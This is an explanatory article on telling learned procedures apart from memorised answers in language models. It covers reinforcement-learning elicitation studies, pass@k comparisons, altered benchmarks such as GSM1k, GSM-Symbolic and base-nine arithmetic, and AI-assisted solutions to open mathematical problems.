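| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

No judge reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. The two newer judges rejected most solutions whose final answer was wrong, but were more lenient when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

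A single altered number is a mild error that a judge might reasonably treat as a slip. The judges also distinguish between some sets of solutions. Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6% of the correct answers from older Qwen models, but 94.8% of those from newer models. The lead that Wen and colleagues found may therefore reflect a real difference in the solutions, but their judge cannot establish that the difference was in how sound the reasoning was.

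The programming results are harder to attribute to guessing, but they conflict. Wen and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, in which a trained model kept its lead over its base model on programming problems. Whether the base model catches up may depend on the model, the problems and the length of training.

### Rewards given at random

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to contain much information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), in its review of research on faulty rewards, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

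Random rewards serve as a control here, as Hewitt and Liang's random labels did for probes. The rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them. In this experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random ones did. Without the random-reward run, a researcher might have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain to the correct rewards.

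The gains were mostly specific to this model and this benchmark. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was newer. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- *Clipping.* The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of a word-piece. This limit might favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and doing so more often could raise its score.
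- *Contamination.* Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. Training may have made the Qwen model better at recalling answers it had stored.
- *Model strength.* A model that is already strong may improve under random rewards for reasons that involve neither clipping nor stored answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the contamination explanation by training the same Qwen model on newly generated calculation problems, which it could not have seen. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. With random rewards, it stayed near its original level or made small, unstable gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, its performance collapsed. These results make contamination a plausible cause of the rise on MATH-500. However, the new problems were also of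 a different kind from those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps on one set might not help on the other.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. In its experiments, clipping affected only about 0.1% of updates, and removing it often improved the results. The gains also appeared in some models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that contamination of Qwen's training data does not fully explain them.

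These findings also affect the pass@k comparisons, because Yue and colleagues used mostly Qwen2.5 models. A base model that has memorized the answer to a problem is likely to produce it at least once in 256 attempts. Their base model solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts, but that figure may include problems it had memorized, and a score that high leaves almost no room for training to improve it.

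### What a model can reach within a budget

Pass@256 measures what a model can do in 256 attempts, but the model might be able to do more with more attempts. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle it could write any proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, searching and training. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one, which corresponds to teaching, if it adds new behaviours to the set.

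Their mathematical argument concerns a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the original probability, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and $\beta$ is 0.2. A reward of 1 multiplies the weight of each correct solution by $e^5$, or about 148, and the success rate rises to 60%. If the model had solved the problem once in a billion attempts, the same training would raise the rate only to about 148 in a billion. A large improvement in the score can therefore come from making a rare behaviour common. The formula is only a guide to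 real training, because many developers drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared algorithms.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first two, the behaviour is either common in the original model or rare but found by repeated sampling, and training elicits it. In the third, the behaviour lies behind a *barrier*, because it takes a series of steps that are each unlikely. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, a complete solution appears once in ten billion attempts. But a system that can check each step and keep the good ones needs only about a hundred tries, ten for each step. Reinforcement learning combined with such a search can create an ability. In the fourth situation, the original model has no practical chance of producing the behaviour, and training needs new information from outside, such as a stronger model's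 solutions.

On this account, the type of training method does not determine whether it elicits an ability or teaches one. Fine-tuning on examples can teach an ability if the examples contain something new. If reinforcement learning only reweights the model's own attempts, it can only elicit abilities the model already has.

However, the budget matters a great deal. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 23% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but is almost certain to within 10,000. The same training could therefore count as creation under the smaller budget and elicitation under the larger. Li and Liu accept that the distinction is relative to the budget and to how the tester samples from the model. Excess description length would avoid having to choose these, but it does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

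### Borrowing 4% of the text

If the trained model's solutions are mostly within the base model's reach, a little help might be enough for the base model to write them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with reinforcement learning.

They had the two models write solutions together. At each step, both models ranked the possible next word-pieces. If their first choices were the same, the base model drew a word-piece according to its own probabilities. The first choices differed for about 4% of the word-pieces, and in those cases the trained model's choice was used. The table compares this method with several others.

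| How the solution is written | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, but taking the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, borrowing the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

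Taking 4% of the text from the trained model recovered 90.5% of that model's gain on a single attempt. Just starting every solution with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

The base model wrote 96% of the text, but this does not show that it had the ability all along, because the borrowed word-pieces carry information. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 word-pieces, of which about 250 were borrowed. If the base model had given each of these a probability of one in four, each would supply 2 bits, for a total of 500 bits. The answer to an AIME problem contains fewer than 10 bits. Similarly, if a teacher chooses one word in every 25 of a student's essay, always where the teacher would have written something different, the essay does not show that the student could have written it alone.

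Zhang and colleagues examined the words that the base model borrowed from the trained model in 38 successful solutions to problems it had failed 16 times on its own. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording and only 2% were numbers, so the trained model was not simply supplying the calculations. But ordinary words can also steer a solution. In one case, the base model had reached a total of 809 when it borrowed the word "Wait", and it then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

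The opening word is better evidence of elicitation. It was the same for all 120 problems, so it cannot have given the base model information about any particular one. But its effect was modest compared with the noise. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%.

More of the gain came from choices later in the solution, and simple rules did not reproduce it. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, such as after a formula and a heading, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. They suggest that the training may have made the model better at recognizing when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, the base model could already check its reasoning when something prompted it to, and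 the training taught it, at least in part, when to check, which it also needs to solve these problems reliably.

The training also seems to do more than make the base model's probable solutions more probable. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same effect with *power sampling*, which aims to sample solutions in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, in this case the fourth. On MATH-500 this recovered about 18% of the trained model's gain. On AIME it was no better than always taking the base model's first choice. But the sampler often got stuck in repetition or reached no answer, so a better one might recover more.

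With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could not reach. The results do show that the trained model's choices can be useful even when it solves no more problems than the base model.

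### Problems that the model never solves

Reinforcement learning has a particular difficulty with the problems that would extend a model's range most. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}.$$

Here, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 8 fail, every reward equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

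The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

The chance that at least one of 8 attempts succeeds is 57% if the model solves the problem a tenth of the time, 7.7% if it solves it a hundredth of the time, and 0.8% if it solves it a thousandth of the time.

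Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to train models to solve such problems. They first had the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, to find those it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems. They ran this process three times, so each model was trained on between 60 and 103 of the teacher's solutions in total.

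Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total.

The researchers calculate that a model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. If its true rate is 0.5%, it will fail all 256 attempts more than a quarter of the time. The starting model might therefore have solved some of the 226 problems on a second run. The average rise in pass@256 does not have this weakness, because it also counts the losses.

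The low starting scores are a bigger concern. Cai and colleagues call all five starting models base models, although three had already been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. One of these three, a DeepSeek model built for reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. Their Qwen3-8B also scored 0%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20% for a base model of the same family and size. The set-up may have held the starting models back. A limit on solution length can have this effect. When Taşaltı and colleagues quadrupled the limit for two small Qwen models, pass@64 on AIME rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Part of the improvement in the curriculum study might likewise come from removing an obstacle.

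If the improvement is real, the teacher's solutions probably contribute a lot to it. They bring in information from outside the model, which Li and Liu regard as one route to creating an ability. But the study compares only the starting models, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full method. It has no version that learned from the teacher without the later reinforcement learning, which would show how much that later stage contributed.

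Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, reports higher scores after reinforcement learning without any correct solutions from a teacher. During training, each prompt to Mathstral-7B contained a problem and a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. The test prompts contained no such solutions. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model scored 14.2 points higher than the original on AIME 2025 and 9.0 points higher on AIME 2026. Thirteen of the 60 problems went from no correct answers to at least one. Deng presents this as a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, and suggests that the irrelevant solutions led the model to explore more widely.

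The differences between the models shrank to about 2.5 and 3 points when both used Mathstral's usual prompt format. Lucky answers are also a serious problem with so many attempts. Picking numbers at random would be expected to solve about 64% of AIME 2025, compared with 58.4% for the original model and 72.6% for the trained one. A model can therefore score higher by spreading its guesses over more numbers. Guessing is harder to credit for the large gain on one AIME 2026 problem, where pass@1024 rose from 0% to 100%. Programming problems with thorough tests would give clearer evidence.

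## Changing one rule of a familiar task

Comparing a model before and after training requires both versions, and outsiders often have only the finished one. They can still change the test so that the new questions need the same procedure as the originals but have different answers. A model that can carry out the procedure should answer both sets correctly, while memorized answers should help only with the originals.

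Addition in another number base is a simple example. In base ten, ten units make one of the next column. In base nine, nine units do, and the digit 9 does not exist. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes one group of nine with nothing left over, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100. Only the number at which we carry has changed, so a model that knows how carrying works should manage both. (The sum 23 + 14 would be useless for this test, because it is 37 in both bases.)

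A tester can also make smaller changes, such as writing new questions of the same kind or replacing the names and numbers in the old ones. A bigger change rules out more explanations of a high score but makes a drop in score harder to interpret.

### New questions of the same kind

GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, has been public since 2021, so its questions may be in many models' training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model.

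Any model would do worse on GSM1k if its problems were harder than GSM8K's, so the researchers matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem in 21.8% of attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was probably no harder.

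Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2's accuracy, for example, fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. One exception was a model with a large drop that gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers' training method may have leaked the solutions without the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so the researchers think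 a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant facts

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Another version added a fact that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. The paper tested 25 models, all with eight examples in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of six of them.

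| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference, and changing the numbers made more. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

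The drops in the third column may be partly noise. Each original score comes from only 100 problems, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) argued for basic statistical tests in such studies. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original problems as exact. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver who understands a problem will solve it again whenever only the names change, so a single failure on a renamed problem is informative. Gemma 2 9B did fail some renamed versions of problems it had solved, which shows that it was not perfectly consistent, but a model can have an ability without using it perfectly every time.

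Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Accuracy changed significantly for eight of them, where chance alone would produce about one. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. With only 100 templates, though, the test could miss a real drop of a few points.

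The remaining drops seem to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program for each problem and had the computer do the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models relied on learned patterns.

The drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant facts are far too large to be noise. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

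But a reader might take the mention of the small kiwis as a hint not to count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation. The original problems with irrelevant facts were never released, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a fact to each of 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop in accuracy as in 2024. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the added facts to be truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

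The GPT-4o tested was the version current in 2024, so its recovery must come from the change in the questions and not from progress in the models. However, the filter may have made the questions too easy. Facts that GPT-5.5 finds clearly irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore, and a second model used as the filter kept 36% of the facts, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error from 2024. One problem gave the current prices of some school supplies and asked what Liam should pay now. It also mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took 10% off.

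### Changed conventions

Changing only the names and numbers in a task leaves its rules the same, so a narrow routine can still succeed. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one rule in each of 11 tasks and explained the change in the prompt. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM-2.

A model might fail such a task because it has ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 28 is 30, but a model still counting in base ten would answer 29. The table shows GPT-4's results on five of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

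| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers, in base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program does, if list positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET, with the rule for one attribute reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
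| Judge whether a conclusion follows, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

If GPT-4's only problem had been misunderstanding the base, it should have scored close to 90% in base nine. The check was also hard enough to detect a model that ignored the rule, since Claude and PaLM-2 passed only about half of it. That result also makes their near-zero scores in base nine less informative. In chess, GPT-4 passed every check but did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

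Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill at these tasks but also relied on procedures specific to the usual rules. Models that did better under the usual rule mostly did better under the changed one too, which the researchers take as a sign that part of the skill carries over.

A model can sometimes avoid the new rule by translating the question into the familiar task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints several answers to 66 + 50 in base seven. Some carry at seven, while others convert the numbers to base ten, add 48 and 35 to get 83, and convert back to 146. Both methods are correct. A model that reliably converts can add in base seven, but its success is not evidence that it can carry at seven.

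### Whether the altered task is simply harder

A drop in performance is evidence of a narrow routine only if the two versions of the task are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the versions may differ in difficulty. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than sums in base ten, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol.

Their results for other bases show that unfamiliarity, and not just difficulty, must account for part of the drop. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, while bases nine and eleven are rare. Base sixteen has the most digit combinations to keep track of, so GPT-4 should do worst in it if only difficulty mattered. But it scored 74.0% in base sixteen and 56.5% in base eleven. It also did better in base eight (60.2%) than in base nine (38.6%), although the two are about equally hard.

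People would probably slow down in base nine too. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would make more mistakes under time pressure but get the sums right with enough time. This is Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A fair comparison would measure people on both versions of the task, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did for GSM1k.

Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base nine and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base eight. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained in base nine. The rise is just as important, because it shows that the first score greatly understated what GPT-4 could do with a suitable prompt. The examples may have taught GPT-4 to carry at nine, or they may only have led it to use an ability it already had.

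Partial success can also come from a general procedure that a model carries out unreliably. Suppose it handles each column of a sum correctly with probability $s$, independently of the others. Its accuracy on sums with $d$ columns is then

$$A = s^d.$$

With $s = 0.62$, the formula predicts 38% accuracy for two-digit numbers and 15% for four-digit numbers, close to GPT-4's scores of 38.6% and 14.6% in base nine. For three-digit numbers it predicts 24%, but GPT-4 scored 32.2%. In bases eleven and sixteen, accuracy fell faster than the formula allows.

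In base ten, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% between two and four digits. A well-practised routine with few errors would produce this slower decline. Wu and colleagues suggest that it reflects memorised answers, which do not get harder to recall as sums get longer. But GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored most of the answers, because there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers.

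A model can score 40% because it solves the same 40% of sums every time or because it has a 40% chance on each sum. Pass@32, the share of sums it solves at least once in 32 attempts, can distinguish these cases, since it will be 40% in the first and close to 100% in the second. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at sums and multiplications in bases seven and ten, with numbers of up to ten digits. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ widely in how many problems they eventually solved.

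### Newer models under changed rules

Later models handle unfamiliar bases much better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four models on number puzzles in various bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle, even when the researchers replaced the symbols with random tokens from the models' vocabulary. The 2023 test used two-digit sums instead of puzzles, so comparing the results does not show exactly how much the drop has shrunk since GPT-4.

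Other rule changes still lower scores, at least for small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems stated rules that contradicted familiar facts, the score of a model with 7 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The score of a model with 3 billion weights fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models' written reasoning showed them reverting to what they had memorised.

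*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed only the data in the tables, keeping the wording of each question and the steps needed to answer it. Added difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation for a drop in accuracy than it was in the base-nine test. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall on questions that only required looking up an entry, which shows that it could read the altered tables. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points on harder questions and by 18.9 points on the hardest. Stronger models did better, but a gap between the original and altered tables remained. Apparently, a model can use a changed fact when it only has to look it up, but return to the familiar one partway through a longer series of steps.

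### Telling the explanations apart

As with the three systems that scored 100% on two-digit sums, a tester needs more than one altered test, and should look at the wrong answers as well as the score. These are the results to expect from a model that relies only on memorised answers, a narrow routine or a general procedure:

| Test | Memorised answers | Narrow routine | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
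| New questions of the same kind | Large drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |
| New names and numbers | Large drop | Little drop, unless the routine depends on details of the old questions | Little or no drop |
| A changed rule that the model has understood | Large drop | Large drop, even with more time | A smaller drop, which shrinks with time or exemplars |
| Answer to 27 + 62 in base nine | 89, or a guess | 89 | 100, with occasional slips such as 90 |

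The answers 89 and 90 are both wrong, but for different reasons. A model that answers 89 has added in base ten, while one that answers 90 has carried correctly from the first column but not from the second, so it applied the new rule inconsistently. Marking both answers simply as wrong hides this difference.

In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell much further in base nine than it would have if the model had a dependable general procedure. But GPT-4 recovered most of the loss when given examples, which a routine fixed to base ten could not have done, so its results do not fit any one column.

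### Altered tests as training material

An altered test loses its value as models train on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so a developer can use them to generate as many practice problems as it likes. Wu and colleagues also released their data and prompts. A model that adds correctly in base nine today may have been trained on such problems, so its success is weaker evidence of a general procedure than it would have been in 2023.

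Such practice may not carry over to further changes, as with the reworded murder mysteries. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems, each with one added condition, such as a second price cut partway through a phone call. The model became slightly better at new problems with one added condition and worse at problems with two.

A tester can make it unlikely that a model has trained on the exact rule being tested by choosing the rule at random for each test, for example a base between 5 and 40 with a shuffled set of digit symbols. Developers could train a model on that whole family of tasks, but if it learned to add in any base, with any symbols, it would have acquired a general procedure for addition.

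## Problems whose answers nobody knew

Changing the rules of a familiar task guards against recalled answers only until developers train on the changed version. An *open problem*, which mathematicians have posed but not solved, offers better protection. If nobody has found the answer, it cannot be in the training data, so a model that solves the problem cannot be recalling the solution. In 2026, AI models solved many such problems, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

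### Whether a problem is really open

A problem can appear on a list of open problems after someone has solved it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that the model had found ten existing papers containing solutions, and that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

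An obscure problem may also have a published solution that is worded differently, like the semantic duplicates that string filters miss. This is much less likely for a famous problem, because many specialists would recognise a solution if they saw one.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$, because most points have four neighbours.

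A finer grid has more pairs at distance 1. If the spacing is $1/\sqrt{65}$, two points are 1 apart when they are $a$ columns and $b$ rows apart and $a^2+b^2=65$. Since 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, there are 16 such steps, counting direction. Most points in a large grid therefore have 16 others at distance 1, which makes about $8n$ pairs.

The *Gaussian integers*, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$ and $i=\sqrt{-1}$, explain why 65 works so well. It is 5 × 13, and both primes split further: 5 is $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 is $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives numbers such as $4+7i$ and $8-i$, which correspond to the steps. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer relative to the spacing, so the grid needs more points. With the best balance, the number of pairs is about

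$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. By a rough estimate, this guarantee exceeds the grid's count only when $n$ has more than 10²⁰ digits, so nobody could have found the result by trying small arrangements on a computer.

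The model had to find a replacement for the Gaussian integers, and its proof uses more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more steps of length 1. It also had to show that suitable systems exist, which it did with infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they were relevant to distances in the plane.

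Most of the literature would have misled the model, because mathematicians generally believed that Erdős was right. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reports that one OpenAI researcher ran the model and two others checked the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper.

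### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns *polynomial maps*, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is invertible *locally*, so nearby points never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that such a map is also invertible *globally*, so no two points land on the same spot, however far apart.

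In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a post that began "hello there", as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. He had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map takes three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ to

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
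\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for instance, $1+xy$ is −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

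Finding the map is far harder than checking it, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant term must be zero for the determinant to be constant. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, that can be adjusted to meet these 1,329 conditions. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

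Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which Tao sets out in steps:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic one $Q$ to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$. It can therefore come from three different pairs: $L_1$ with $L_2L_3$, $L_2$ with $L_1L_3$, or $L_3$ with $L_1L_2$. Multiplication is not globally invertible.
2. Require that $L$ and $Q$ have no root in common, and fix their scale. A small change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root came from $L$. Multiplication is locally invertible.
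3. Restrict the cubics to a three-dimensional slice. For one kind of slice, the pairs that produce these cubics form a space that a polynomial change of variables turns into ordinary three-dimensional space. Multiplication on this space is the counterexample.

Tao checks the last step by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The steps show the structure behind the map, but not how Claude Fable 5 arrived at the map.

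There is also some direct evidence that the answer was not already stored. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open.

It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. A person who suggests where to look or notices which attempts are promising supplies information, just as a stronger model's word-pieces do. The result is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of what the model can do alone than of what a mathematician and a model can do together.

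### Counting results across mathematics

Two spectacular results could be exceptions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

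The ranking depends on mentions in papers, so AI companies could not fill the list with problems their models happened to solve. However, the results djbinder describes include work by people with heavy AI assistance, so the 32 do not measure what models can do unaided.

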